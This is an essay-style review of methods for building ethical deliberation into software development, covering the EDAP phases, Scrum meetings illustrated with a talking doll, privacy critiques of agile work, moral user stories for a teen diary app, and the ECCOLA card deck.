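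If the judgement is positive, the team goes on to technical feasibility; if it is negative, the team returns to the values in phase II. The working paper gives no reason for this rule, but it makes sense if a negative judgement often means that the team has misunderstood what somebody wants. Suppose the team rejects the feature because it would produce a score for every employee. It returns to phase II, asks the works council directly, and learns that employees object to the scores but would welcome help after abusive calls. The team then considers a version that selects calls without storing names, examines its biases, and reaches a different judgement.

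The new version in this illustration is also a new technical option, and technical options belong to phase I. If the team changed only its list of values, it would be judging the same feature again. A more serious problem is that the tables contain no instruction to abandon a feature after two or three negative judgements, so a team under pressure could repeat the loop until it reached a positive one. One remedy would be to require a written statement of what has changed since the last round.

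### Phases VII and VIII: building and testing

In phase VII the team works out how to apply its judgement to the design. It considers the different kinds of user, the interface, the parts of the system that users don't see, and where people will use it. The working paper illustrates the difficulty with a different feature, working-time tracking, for which the team asks whether it can build the software without violating employees' rights and how much it can reasonably ask of them. The team also records which moral demands it cannot build in and why, then asks again whether it wants to develop the feature.

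Zuber and colleagues don't apply this phase to the call centre, but a team might give trainers, and not supervisors, access to the selected calls. It might also design the interface to show no mood score beside an employee's name and have the system delete each selection after 30 days. These measures are fairly easy to program, but the software cannot stop the company from running a different analysis on the original recordings, which the company keeps anyway. To prevent that, the team would need an agreement between the company and the works council.

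Software that can't prevent misuse may still discourage it. In bidt's *Ethics and software*, the project leader Alexander Pretschner suggests logging who has looked at which data and when. Such a log would probably deter a curious supervisor more than management determined to misuse the data, because management could decide who reads the log.

In phase VIII the team uses technical tests and observation to check whether the system meets the standards. Zuber and colleagues ask what this check could look like, how much technical effort it would take and what would make good test cases, but they don't answer these questions for the call centre. The team could, for example, try to open a selected call with a supervisor's account and confirm that deleted selections are gone. It could also compare error rates for employees with different accents. Six months after the launch, it could ask employees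 whether anyone has used a selected call against them, which would also reveal some of the emergent bias that nobody could observe in phase III.

Someone has to decide in advance what counts as passing, for example whether the software passes if it misjudges 20 percent of calls by native speakers and 28 percent of calls by others. The scheme contains no threshold and no instruction for what to do after a failed test. The only formal way to return to an earlier phase is a negative judgement in phase VI, so a team would have to decide for itself that a failed test reopens the deliberation.

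### Reasons on record, but no ranking

Zuber and colleagues justify the lack of a ranking rule by appealing to ordinary morality and law. A consequentialist can in principle calculate an answer to every conflict, but ordinary morality and law also contain duties and rights, and no general method resolves conflicts among these. Even the duty to help an injured person depends on the situation, such as how much danger the helper would face. A formula that ranked privacy against training would therefore have to be based on one contested theory.

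This seems a fair defence, but it makes the scheme's value depend heavily on the written record. In the call-centre example, the record lets a reader compare the word "unlikely" with the earlier illegal use, or notice that nobody asked the customers. An unrecorded discussion would have hidden both. However, the working paper doesn't identify the "third parties" who would read the record. They could be the works council, a court or nobody. The paper also gives no reader the power to reopen a decision.

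The working paper also leaves the development team to decide whether to build the system and how to build and use it. This is hard to reconcile with the group's hierarchy of decisions, in which the company decides whether a product should exist. Perhaps the developers' decision should be read as a recommendation with reasons, which the company could overrule but could not claim to be unaware of.

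Zuber and colleagues expect the scheme to fit into existing processes without much extra work, but they give no figures on time. For one feature of the call-centre software, a careful team would need to consult several groups, study at least one code of ethics, look into the company's past, weigh options and devise tests. That could well take longer than programming the feature. Their expectation is more plausible for routine changes, because most of these raise no moral conflict and the team could skip most of the questions.

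Haas and Sessler consider the scheme's basic idea sound but doubt that industry will find it easy to use. They find the scheme hard to understand and apply without help, and think its philosophical vocabulary, such as "deontological" and "consequentialist", distances it from its users. They also object that Zuber and colleagues list moral questions for each phase without explaining how to use them within an established method such as Scrum, or how to turn the answers into software.

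The objection to the vocabulary is easier to answer. A team can leave out phase V, where the theories appear, and someone could reword "descriptive value analysis" as "what do the people involved care about?" The objection about practice is more serious, and Zuber and colleagues partly concede it in the working paper. They write only that it is "conceivable" to include deliberation in Scrum's meetings, and that they are still studying how best to do this.

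Haas and Sessler prefer the Ethics Canvas for ease of use, because it resembles a worksheet that many companies already know. But they find that it doesn't take a team beyond the initial concept, and Zuber and colleagues' complaint that such sheets don't help with conflicts also applies to it. The canvas is easier to use partly because it leaves out the hardest part of the work. Haas and Sessler propose writing moral requirements as backlog items, which at least gives teams a definite place to put an answer from phase VI.

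### From eight phases to three

The group later simplified the scheme. In 2022 it distinguished three modes of thinking (recognising what matters, weighing it and applying the result), which a team can use in any order during a project. In a Vienna lecture, *Software Can Do Wrong*, Pretschner (2023) reduced the eight phases to five activities: describing the system, analysing values, moving from values to requirements and mechanisms, reviewing the system ethically, and verifying it. This version no longer has separate headings for bias, conflict and judgement.

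The analysis of values became more detailed, however. Pretschner lists six types of values: those of the company, the profession, digital technology in general, data, the field of use and the particular context. These types could help a team fill in the lines that the call-centre example leaves blank. For example, privacy and security matter for almost any digital product, protection from constant monitoring matters especially in workplace software, and the earlier illegal use of data matters only at this company. A team that relied on general codes would probably identify privacy but overlook the company's history.

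Pretschner also shifted the emphasis from reaching a yes-or-no verdict to starting with values and continuing to think about mechanisms to implement them. This suits software, where a team can often find a version that most people accept. But a team that always asks how to build the sentiment analysis responsibly may never ask whether to build it. In Phase VI of the 2020 version, the team at least had to answer that question.

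In their 2026 book, Gogoll and Zuber treat identifying and deciding in separate chapters, as remedies for different problems. Identifying addresses moral uncertainty, where a team does not yet know which aspects of its software are morally significant. Deciding addresses moral indecisiveness, where a team sees a conflict, such as safety against autonomy, but cannot settle it. The call-centre team would be uncertain if it had never considered that supervisors might use the selected calls, and indecisive if it knew this but couldn't choose between the trainers and the works council. More information would mainly help with the uncertainty.

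The last step is to embed the decision in the product and the way people work on it. The eight phases fit this division fairly well: teams identify in phases I to III, decide in IV to VI, and embed in VII and VIII. The new names are plainer than the old ones, and the book connects the work to agile teams' meetings and to the product owner, which addresses much of Haas and Sessler's criticism.

Even a clear procedure can fail if the people using it don't recognise that what they know matters ethically. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) describes a developer who knows that a cache, a temporary store that speeds up a program, keeps data for 72 hours after deletion. The developer sees this as an ordinary technical compromise, while managers who understand the users' situation don't know about the cache. If the developer does raise a concern, colleagues may accept the technical part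 but dismiss the moral part as outside a developer's expertise. Gogoll concludes that no single measure, such as training, a review board, a reporting channel or a workshop, can close this gap.

EDAP helps to the extent that it puts technical facts and stakeholders' concerns in one document. But the developer has to notice that the cache matters before anyone can enter it under "technical bias". A call-centre team might do better with a more specific question, such as "which recordings still exist after an employee has been told they were deleted?"

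## Where deliberation happens in a Scrum project

A development team needs time to work through the EDAP questions. In a book chapter written after its 2022 article on agile methods, the Munich group places ethical deliberation in the meetings that a Scrum team already holds, and adds a preparatory period called "sprint 0" before the regular sprints. During sprint 0, the team fixes the product's normative horizon, the values and moral limits for everything it builds afterwards. The team weighs conflicts in sprint planning, and developers translate the decisions into functions when they write code. The team checks the result in the sprint review and may change the normative horizon in the retrospective.

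The group distinguishes three kinds of thinking. Disclosive thinking, a term it takes from Philip Brey, means finding out which facts about a product matter morally. Weighing means reaching a decision when reasons conflict, and it includes recognising what a team may not trade away. The makers of a medical device, for instance, may not trade off healing against profit or an attractive design. Applicative thinking turns a decision into a technical function or some other measure. The group draws the three as interlocking gear wheels because developers working on a technical solution often notice a value that everyone had missed.

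### Sprint 0

The team begins by collecting values, much as in phase II of the EDAP scheme. The product owner and the client then identify the values central to the product and add them to the backlog. The team does this early partly so that nobody ends up working on a project that violates their core values. The group expects employees to accept the company's purpose to some degree before the discussion starts, whether the company makes toys or weapons. Sprint 0 will therefore be of little help to a developer who objects to weapons as such, though the developer may learn of the conflict early.

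The group sorts the collected values by where they come from. Techno-generic values, such as privacy, security and transparency, matter for any digital product because of the nature of the technology. Structural values come from the area of life in which people will use the product. For a toy, they include honesty, kindness and the welfare of children. Here the group draws on "advocatory ethics", in which others speak for people who are too immature to claim their own rights. Codes of conduct for developers mostly list techno-generic values, so a team that relied on them alone might build a doll that encrypts its conversations with a child but is unkind to the child.

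At this stage, ethical theory serves only to help the team notice ethical concerns. For example, the team imagines a television that switches itself off when an elderly viewer has not drunk enough water. Drinking more water is good for the viewer, but many people would dislike a world in which appliances discipline adults. A team that asked only about health would probably miss this concern.

### A talking doll

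The group's main example is an internet-connected doll that chats with children. Four developers, Alice, Bob, Claire and David, build it, using ChatGPT for the conversation. Because the manufacturer buys ChatGPT as a service, the group treats the doll as ordinary software.

While the team discusses the doll's network functions, Bob points out that anyone who can see when the doll is active can infer when somebody is home. This conflicts with the privacy the team promised in sprint 0. Claire suggests sending dummy data at random times to hide the family's habits.

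Encryption would not solve Bob's problem, because a burglar only needs to know when the doll sends data and how much. Random dummy data might not solve it either. Suppose the doll sends 40 bursts of data on a day when the child plays with it and none when the family is away. If the team adds about 30 dummy bursts a day, the burglar sees roughly 70 on some days and 30 on others, and can still tell when the family is away. The doll would have to send more dummy data on quiet days, in clusters that resemble a real conversation. The team could test this by giving someone a month of traffic records and asking which days the family was away.

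Even perfect dummy traffic would hide the child's habits only from outsiders. The company that runs the language model would still receive the child's questions, so keeping the privacy promise from sprint 0 requires at least one more backlog item.

In the next sprint, Alice asks what the doll should say when a child wants to know whether Santa Claus exists. An honest answer could hurt the child, but a reassuring one would be a lie. Questions about where babies come from raise a similar problem. The group gives no answer. The doll could suggest asking a parent, which would avoid lying to the child or disappointing them, at least until they noticed that it did this only with certain questions. The group admits that a development team cannot settle every such question during a sprint. It wants psychologists to contribute, and it thinks a broader group might have to decide the doll's purpose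 before development begins.

One sprint later, David proposes that the speech recognition should also work for children from minorities and children who are not native speakers. Kindness and non-discrimination then depend on the training data. By the sprint review, David has not had enough time to train the system on varied speech, so the team creates a backlog item for a later sprint. This is realistic, but it shows how a value can be postponed. If the definition of done had included a maximum error rate for each group of children, the team could not have released the feature, whereas a new backlog item has to compete with everything else the client wants. The group says that the product owner should check particularly sensitive work for its ethical suitability, and a threshold would give the product owner something definite to check.

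The team can revise the horizon in the retrospective. Suppose David finds that the doll sometimes insults its user, as early versions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot did. The team might then drop free access to information from the doll's values and consider a filter. The retrospective seems an odd place for this decision, because stakeholders attend the review instead. Parents who helped choose the values in sprint 0 would be absent when the developers removed one. It would be safer for the team to propose the change in the retrospective and for the product owner to discuss it with stakeholders at the next review.

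### What happens when the team cannot decide

The group wants most of the deliberation to happen in sprint planning, when the team discusses which backlog items to take on. The team should have room to raise ethical questions about each item, but the group expects most items to need no such discussion, especially minor improvements and highly technical features. The doll example casts doubt on the exemption for technical features, since Bob found the privacy problem in an item about the network. Gogoll has since described a similar case in insurance, where a data engineer adds a step that converts customers' addresses into locations. The risk scores then reflect the demographic make-up of each neighbourhood, but the engineer regards the step as routine. A team could reduce this danger by checking whether each technical item creates, sends or keeps data that the product did not handle before.

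Scrum limits the planning meeting to about four hours for a two-week sprint. If the team discusses twelve items, it has 20 minutes for each, including the technical questions. If it can't reach a decision on a feature in that time, it returns the feature to the product owner with a list of the points of disagreement and picks another item for the sprint. The product owner can consult an ethics specialist while the developers carry on with other work.

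This rule keeps the team from arguing endlessly or approving something because the meeting is nearly over. However, it is based on the assumption that leaving something out is safe, which is true of most new features but not of most protections. If the team disagreed about the dummy traffic, the next version of the doll would ship without it. The team could avoid this by linking the protection to the feature that makes it necessary, so that the doll's network connection would also have to wait until they agreed.

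The product owner could also propose the same feature again two weeks later, unchanged, when the people who objected may be tired of the subject. The group's requirement to record the points of contention helps, provided somebody compares the record with the new proposal.

### Five reasons for using agile methods

Zuber and colleagues give five reasons why agile methods suit ethical deliberation: many companies already use them, they give developers autonomy, they rely on teamwork, they keep the discussion concrete, and they bring it to an end. Most of the support for these reasons comes from general research on work and organisations. The group also called for further research on which Scrum meetings suit deliberation best.

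The popularity of agile methods is mainly a practical reason to build ethical deliberation into them. A company would probably refuse to change its whole way of working for the sake of ethics, but adding a topic to an existing meeting takes little effort. A company can also experiment, for instance by holding a short ethics discussion after the daily meeting once a fortnight. A proposal that ignored agile methods would therefore have few users, but this does not show that the methods are good for ethics.

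Some evidence suggests that the addition is feasible. *Integrating Sustainability Concerns into Agile Software Development Process* (2024) describes a company that wanted to consider sustainability but did not know how. Its team held a workshop with a ready-made framework, ranked possible effects of its planned software by likelihood and impact, and then reviewed sustainability in every sprint retrospective. The case shows that a team can keep discussing a value from sprint to sprint, though this one needed an outside method to get started. The evidence comes from a single company, and regular discussion of a value may still have little effect on the software.

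The more ambitious argument, from autonomy, is that developers who only carry out detailed orders have little reason to think about ethics, and that managers often lack the technical knowledge to do it for them. The group cites a laboratory experiment by Stein and Untertrifaller (2020), in which workers who preferred an ethical working environment performed better when they were responsible for it than when someone imposed it on them. This result is about performance, which is different from noticing a moral problem.

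*"Sorry for bugging you so much." Exploring Developers' Behavior Towards Privacy-Compliant Implementation* (2025) reports a more direct test. In this laboratory study, 30 professional developers spent an average of almost three and a half hours implementing requirements for a health application and were then interviewed. The researchers found that the developers lacked privacy awareness and tended to see privacy requirements as too complex to implement. Autonomy therefore does not supply moral insight, though it seems necessary for the group's approach because developers without any freedom could not act on such an insight.

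Teamwork helps because members of a Scrum team have to know roughly what the others are doing. They can more easily spot problems that arise when two components interact, and nobody has to set up a special ethics meeting among people who otherwise never talk. This works within a team, but large products usually involve several. Gogoll cites a 2023 study by Widder and Nafus, who found that dividing software into modules encourages engineers to pass responsibility on to whoever builds the next part. Bob and Claire, who can discuss the doll's traffic over lunch, may never meet the people who run the language model.

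Concreteness, which the group calls "techno-ethical realism", is probably the best of the five reasons. Each sprint ends with something that works, so the team can examine how it behaves instead of speculating. Bob's worry about burglars would have been hard to formulate before anyone had thought about how the doll connects to the internet. The group also likes that concrete work limits the scope of debate, and says that engineers can think about a drone's technology without settling what makes a war just.

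The same focus can hide slower effects. A child's growing attachment to a doll might take months to show, so a two-week sprint would reveal almost nothing about it. The group also mentions Instagram, whose founders did not set out to make teenagers feel insecure about their looks. Agile development faces the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't reliably predict a technology's consequences until it is in wide use, when it has become hard to change. Frequent updates make the software easier to change but do little to change its users' habits. The group therefore wants deliberation to continue throughout the product's life.

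The last reason is that sprints force a decision. A conscientious team can deliberate on moral questions indefinitely, and worry about not having done enough may hold up the work. The group appeals to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing. Someone who satisfices sets an "aspiration level", a standard of what is good enough, and takes the first option that meets it, whereas someone who maximises keeps looking for the best one.

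A time limit differs from satisficing because a satisficer stops on finding an acceptable option, while a timed meeting stops when the time is up, whatever the team has found. The rule about undecided features reduces this difference, since a team that runs out of time without an acceptable option builds nothing. But this works only if the team decides beforehand what counts as acceptable. For the doll, the standard might be that a person with a month of traffic records can do no better than guess when the family was away. Without a standard, a team with ten minutes left will be tempted to call whatever it has good enough.

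Satisficing also favors whoever speaks first, since the team adopts the first acceptable option. The group devised its scheme partly to limit the influence of persuasive colleagues, so a team might do better to collect two or three options before comparing any of them with the standard.

### Does agile development weaken privacy?

Some privacy researchers think that agile development creates part of the problem that the Munich group wants to solve with it. In *Privacy after the Agile Turn*, Gürses and van Hoboken (2018) argue that the assumptions behind privacy regulation have become outdated because companies now deliver software as a service, run it in the cloud and develop it with agile methods. It is harder to say who is responsible for a product made of many modules. Regulators also assume that production has a clear beginning and end, but an online service changes all the time. And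 companies now use data about users to develop software, whether or not they also sell that data.

In *Privacy Research Paradigms, Privacy Engineering and the Agile Turn*, Gürses (2016) illustrates this with a service for making photo albums, which may bundle more than a dozen other services, such as payment, maps, advertising and analytics. When software came in boxes, a customer could buy a program for the same purpose and run it at home.

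Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso (2020), in *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, describe an example much like Claire's dummy data. A company bills customers for what they use, such as roads or electricity, and pays outside services to store the data and calculate the bills. The number of requests to these services could reveal how many customers the company has, so its developers add dummy requests. Later, one of the services moves to a cheaper cloud plan and becomes slower. The company must now either process fewer real requests or weaken the protection by sending fewer dummy ones. The service's official specification has not changed, so the developers have no obvious reason to look at the privacy problem again.

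In the same way, a supplier could undermine Claire and Bob's solution for the doll a year after they check it in one sprint review. Kostova and colleagues also note that dummy traffic makes errors harder to find, because developers cannot easily tell whether an outside service is behaving correctly. Alice, who is trying to get faster replies over an unstable connection, would have a good technical reason to switch Claire's dummy data off temporarily, and it might stay off.

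Agile's reliance on user feedback creates a deeper conflict. Teams improve a product by watching how people use it, and many companies show different versions to different users to see which works better. For the doll, the most useful feedback would be recordings of children talking to it. The more closely the team follows the agile advice to learn from real use, the more it will want data it promised in sprint 0 not to collect. In its chapter presenting the doll, the Munich group mentions Gürses and van Hoboken's argument in one sentence, as a "dual perspective" on its own argument, but does not answer it.

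Part of the criticism applies more to the use of outside services than to Scrum. A Scrum team that built a doll with no internet connection would avoid most of these problems, while a team that planned everything in advance but relied on ten suppliers would have many of them. But Scrum and the use of outside services support each other, because short cycles are much easier when a team can buy finished components.

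Kostova and colleagues reviewed academic methods for building privacy into software and found that three-quarters of them assumed a design that developers settle at the start and never change. Of 118 papers on privacy technologies, only 13 considered that the technology's surroundings might change. A Scrum team looking for help in this literature would often find advice that doesn't suit a project whose design keeps changing.

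Kostova and her co-authors suggest several remedies that keep some form of agile development. Teams could plan more before they start, or a company could coordinate its teams so that somebody can follow the data from one to the next. They also see promise in the legal principle of purpose limitation, which allows companies to use data only for the purpose they collected it for. Developers already like services that do one thing well, so they might like building this limit into the software. For the doll, the speech component could be built so that it cannot pass recordings to the people who analyse sales.

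*SoK* (2025), a review of research on privacy in software development, describes two smaller tools: a form that guides agile teams in writing privacy requirements, and Threat Poker, a card game in which a team identifies threats and estimates the work needed to deal with them. Both would fit easily into sprint planning. *Cloud Native Privacy Engineering through DevPrivOps* (2021) proposes a cycle that covers privacy in both development and operation. This would suit the slow-supplier problem better, because the protection fails long after the planning meeting. The Munich group could adopt the idea fairly easily, since it already wants to extend deliberation to the operation of software. It would then need something to trigger that deliberation, such as repeating the traffic test whenever a supplier changes something or replies begin to slow down.

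### Work that does not fit into sprints

Zuber and colleagues in the Munich group do not recommend agile methods for everything. Besides regulated industries, they name large projects, strongly hierarchical companies and physical products as difficult cases. Engineers often have to settle a physical product's specifications long before anyone starts on the software.

The example largely ignores that the doll is a physical product. By the time Bob raises his concern, the manufacturer may have ordered the microphones, batteries and chips. The developers can still add dummy traffic if the battery can handle it, but it would be too late to add a switch that physically disconnects the microphone. For such a product, the team would have to hold sprint 0 with the hardware engineers before the hardware design is final. The early planning that the IEEE 7000 standard describes is then an advantage,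 and the group accepts that it may be necessary in some contexts.

Some values also require changes outside the software. The group's example is transparency, which may require new policies, new responsibilities and a different company culture. If parents have a right to know what the doll has recorded, somebody has to answer their requests, and a contract has to oblige the supplier of the language model to cooperate. The product owner can put these tasks in the backlog, but the developers cannot complete them. A team might at least refuse to count a feature as done until the arrangements it needs are in place.

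Machine learning causes a different difficulty, because half a training run is usually useless, whereas a developer can finish half the functions of a website and show them to a client. The group therefore treats training a model for one purpose as one sprint, but admits that the relation between agile methods and the established routines for machine learning remains open. This is awkward because a sprint has a fixed length and training may take longer than planned, as David discovered. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour everywhere, so improving recognition for one group of children might make it worse for another.

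It may be easier to divide the work around the model. David could collect recordings in one sprint, measure the error rates for different groups in the next, and retrain the system after that. The early sprints would produce a test that the team can reuse every time the model changes, including when the language model's supplier updates it without asking. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) adapts Scrum to research on such systems. In its version, a sprint on a complex system may in practice end with a demonstration instead of a finished product. A demonstration of the doll could show where it misunderstands children, though it would give little evidence of how often.

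People who write rules for AI worry about the same mismatch. Kelts and Sharma (2023) argue in *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety* that AI safety frameworks will have their intended effect only if their goals are reconciled with how companies actually develop software.

### An ethicist in the team

In 2020, Stuart McLennan and colleagues proposed placing an ethicist in the development team, an arrangement they call the "gold standard". The ethicist should be competent in ethical inquiry and know the team's field. They suggest that university ethicists could support the project from outside if a company cannot pay for this or find the right person.

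The Munich group's view of this proposal softened slightly. In the 2021 preprint of their article, Zuber and colleagues called a permanent ethicist "unattainable" because of the cost and the shortage of suitable people. In the version published a year later, they noted that larger technology companies had begun to employ ethicists, but said it remained to be seen whether there would be enough of them. They still preferred to change the process, because this involves every role in the team.

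The two proposals are closer in practice than they look, because the group also depends on experts, whom the team calls when it has a problem. The group's procedure sends unresolved features to the product owner and, if necessary, to an ethics specialist, and the doll needs advice from psychologists as well.

The 2025 study of developers and privacy gives some reason to doubt that teams will call an expert. Its participants were reluctant to consult privacy experts, often because they feared being a burden. When they did, it was mostly to confirm that their work complied with the requirements, and seldom to ask for guidance. A developer who doesn't recognise a moral problem has even less reason to ask. An ethicist who attends the planning meetings might hear Alice describe the network connection and then ask her who else can see the traffic. Nobody would first have to decide that the matter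 is worth an expert's time.

This is a reason to have an ethicist present, but a company could do that without giving every team its own. A company with six Scrum teams might employ one ethicist to attend the planning meetings of whichever teams are working on the most sensitive features. Someone would still have to notice that an item about faster replies is one of those sensitive features.

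## Turning moral demands into written instructions for developers and coding agents

Once a team has decided what a value requires, someone has to write the decision down in a form that developers will act on. Scrum teams usually write a user story, a short backlog item that describes a feature from a user's viewpoint. Most follow the pattern "As a [kind of user], I want [something], so that [benefit]." Under this sentence, the team lists acceptance criteria, the conditions the feature must meet before the product owner accepts it.

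Haas and Sessler call a story that contains a moral requirement a "moral story". They tried the idea on a diary app for 14- to 16-year-olds that their university in Worms, Germany, was developing. Over twelve weeks, the teenagers record spoken notes about a course they are taking. The app analyses the recordings and tells them how their vocabulary has developed, including their use of technical terms.

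### Three moral stories for a diary app

The app's client had supported the inclusion of people with disabilities for years and did not want its product to contradict that, so the product owner and the client discussed how accessible the app should be. They agreed that teenagers with disabilities should be able to use the recording function without restriction, and that basic German (level A2 on the European scale) should be enough. They decided not to support other languages in the first version.

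In the ordinary user story, a course participant wants to record notes and have them analysed to track how their IT vocabulary is growing. The participant can start and stop a recording, play it back and delete it. The app analyses the recording only after the participant releases it. If the microphone picks up nothing, the app stops recording and tells the participant.

The three moral stories repeat the same wish and change only the person who has it:

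| Course participant | Additional acceptance criteria |
|---|---|
| Cannot speak | The participant can type entries; the analysis also works on text |
| Has basic German (A2) | The analysis works at this level; short pauses do not end the recording; if the analysis has problems, the app sends the recording to a teacher to check |
| Has anomic aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to find words | Pauses do not end the recording; if the analysis has problems, the app sends the recording to a teacher to check |

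This simple technique works well here. A programmer can't tell from the word "inclusion" what to do, but a team that imagines a mute teenager using the app will soon notice that it needs a keyboard. Most of the criteria are also concrete enough to check.

The stories still leave decisions open. The ordinary story requires the recording to stop when nobody speaks, while two of the moral stories require it to continue through pauses, and none of them specifies how long a pause may last. A developer could set the limit at five seconds and believe the app satisfied all the stories, although a teenager with aphasia might need fifteen seconds to find a word. The team would have to agree on a limit, preferably after watching a few such teenagers use the app. The team could also have the app ask before it stops recording.

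The teacher's check creates a conflict that the stories don't cover. Most participants' diaries would go only to the software, but a teacher might listen to those it can't process. These teenagers would give up some privacy to get the same function as everyone else. The ordinary story lets users release a recording for analysis, but a teenager who agrees to computer analysis has not necessarily agreed to let a teacher listen. A fourth moral story could require the app to request separate consent for the teacher's check.

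All three stories concern access, which was the client's main interest. None of them protects a 15-year-old who worries that the vocabulary report will affect a grade. Moral stories help a team express the demands it has already recognised, but they don't ensure that it has found the important ones. A list of values, such as the one in the EDAP scheme, would still be useful before the team writes its stories.

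### Questions for the daily meeting and the retrospective

Haas and Sessler combine Scrum with discourse ethics, a theory developed mainly by the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas. In this theory, people establish what is morally right by reaching agreement in discussion. In sprint planning, the team explicitly identifies which requirements are moral, and the product owner explains their business value. The diary team did not know what A2 German or anomic aphasia meant in practice, so it talked to certified language teachers and read about aphasia.

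In the daily meeting, the product owner goes through four questions with the team:

1. What have I achieved on the moral stories since the last meeting?
2. What do I plan to do on them before the next one?
3. I think it would be morally right to implement my next moral story in this way. What do you think?
4. Was there anything I did not understand or need help with?

The third question departs from Scrum's usual rules because it prompts discussion in a meeting that normally covers only progress and plans. The scrum master keeps the discussion short and stops general moral debates. When the diary team hesitated, the scrum master asked how a user with a speech disability would cope with the proposed solution. That question is probably better than the official one, since a developer can answer it without having a view on what "morally right" means.

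Haas and Sessler consider it inappropriate to question a moral story during detailed planning once the team has committed to it, and they leave such objections for the retrospective. The rule protects the schedule, but it fits poorly with the Munich group's observation that developers often discover a value while working on a technical solution. Someone who realises on the second day of a sprint that teachers would hear private diaries should not have to wait until the sprint ends to challenge the requirement.

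At the sprint review, future users with speech or physical disabilities tried some of the app's functions and gave the team feedback. The team also held three sessions on moral requirements. In these, members listed which moral stories they had completed and which they hadn't, and what had annoyed, pleased or surprised them about the ethical work. They sorted the answers into things to continue and things to improve, voted on the most important improvements and agreed on measurable actions. In the first session, the developers found that they still had trouble understanding what teenagers with disabilities needed, so they decided to interview three of these teenagers and write profiles of typical users.

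### An evaluation with eight developers

At the end of the project, Haas and Sessler gave the eight-person Scrum team and the client separate short questionnaires. The team reported coping well or very well with the method. When asked whether they would have considered social and moral aspects at all without guidance from the product owner and the scrum master, seven members answered "maybe" and one answered "no". The client was satisfied and expected the moral requirements to make the app more successful. Haas and Sessler take the team's answers as initial evidence that their additions can help developers consider such requirements.

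This is weak evidence, partly because it comes from only eight people. "Maybe" is compatible with the method having made a large difference or none, and people are often poor judges of what they would have done in other circumstances. No second team worked without moral stories for comparison. The question also asked about guidance from two colleagues, so the answers don't separate the effect of the written stories from that of an attentive product owner. The client already cared about accessibility and might well have asked for a keyboard anyway.

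Neither questionnaire measured the app itself. A more informative trial would give two teams the same assignment but provide moral stories to only one of them. Teenagers with aphasia could then try to make a diary entry in both apps.

### The ECCOLA cards

The diary team depended on the product owner and the client to think of moral requirements. *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020) describes a deck of cards that researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland developed to help with this. The deck has 21 cards in eight themes, such as transparency and data, and is based mainly on the IEEE's and the European Union's guidelines for artificial intelligence.

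Each card explains why a topic matters, lists questions and gives a practical example, with space for notes. The communication card, for instance, includes questions about the system's purpose, what users learn about how it works, and whether they know they are dealing with an AI system and not a person. The team chooses the cards that seem relevant to each sprint. A product owner can turn the answers into user stories, or a team can use the cards just to start a discussion. The privacy card's question about who decides how the system uses personal data might have led the diary team to think about the teachers.

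The researchers reached this format through several failures. They first made five student teams use RESOLVEDD, a procedure from business ethics. The students talked about ethics more, but their commitment disappeared once the procedure was no longer required. The researchers then tested three versions of ECCOLA on 27 student teams developing ideas for autonomous shipping. These versions prescribed a sequence of steps, which the students found too cumbersome. The students ignored the instructions and picked out individual cards, so the researchers made each card usable on its own and removed the academic references, which no team reported using.

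Later, two members of a blockchain project used an adapted deck alongside Scrum. They used an average of six cards per iteration and gave positive feedback on using the two together. Eight researchers tried the cards at a conference workshop, where one group planned a drone for farmers and the other planned a system for assessing immigration applications.

Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that the cards make people aware of ethical issues and produce a written record of their decisions. The students' notes support this, since they show that teams analysed their ideas and changed some of them. Nobody knows whether the resulting products were better, and the researchers point out that there is no benchmark for when an AI system is ethical enough. According to *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021), nobody had yet analysed ECCOLA beyond its own development and validation.

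Letting teams choose their cards makes the method less work, but it also lets them avoid the awkward ones. A team under time pressure could decide sprint after sprint that the privacy card was not relevant. Writing down which cards the team left out and why would help, and would take only a minute or two.

### Ethical user stories

Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024), in *Making ethics practical*, use the ECCOLA cards to write "ethical user stories", which are like ordinary user stories but have an extra field, the "ethical reference", that identifies the card or guideline behind the story. In an example from a Finnish port project, a passenger wants the system not to store personal data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it. The acceptance criteria require the port to follow European data protection law, tell passengers about its privacy policy, and delete or anonymise identifying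 data within the legal time limit. The ethical reference is ECCOLA card 7, on privacy and data.

The reference makes it easier to trace a feature back to the reason for it. If a developer later wants to keep the passenger data longer, the field shows that the deletion rule protects privacy and isn't just a way to save storage. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) also lists traceability as the strength of such stories, but describes them as hard to scale to larger projects.

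Halme and her co-authors developed the format in three trials, which produced 689 user stories in total:

| Trial | Participants | Stories | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student projects | 15 teams working for a real company, nine of them with ECCOLA cards | 298 | Quality and content |
| Individual exercise | 27 students from the first trial, imaginary system | 137 | Which stories were ethical, and how long they took to write |
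| Port terminals | 51 participants from industry and research in three workshops | 254 | How to write such stories in an industrial project |

The student projects come closest to a controlled experiment. Nine teams received four ECCOLA cards, and six received cards that explained how to write user stories but did not discuss ethics. The researchers judged that 61 percent of the stories from the ECCOLA teams focused mainly on people rather than technology, compared with 31 percent of those from the other teams. The ECCOLA stories also scored somewhat higher on a standard checklist for user stories, which includes whether a story is small and testable.

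However, security came up in 15 percent of the stories in each group, even though one ECCOLA card was about security. The cards therefore seem to have directed the students' attention to users in general more than to the topics printed on them. The ECCOLA teams also had more experience with agile development, which might explain part of the difference in quality.

In the individual exercise, up to five evaluators compared each of the 137 stories with the ECCOLA cards and classified 54 as ethical. Students reported how long they had spent writing 102 of the stories, and the average was 18 minutes. Halme and colleagues found no apparent difference in writing time between ethical stories and others. This is encouraging for companies worried about cost, but the times exclude implementation, and a requirement such as deleting passenger data on time from every backup could take weeks to implement.

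For the port project, the industrial partners discussed selected cards in online workshops and wrote 367 notes, which eight researchers then turned into 254 stories. *Ethical User stories*, by Halme, Agbese and colleagues, describes the passenger part of the project. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021) reports that 193 notes from that part led to 125 stories. The writers enjoyed the work and were relieved to write "plain" user stories once the workshop had dealt with the ethics, but some found it hard to write about an unfamiliar setting. The port partners had not yet confirmed that the stories were right.

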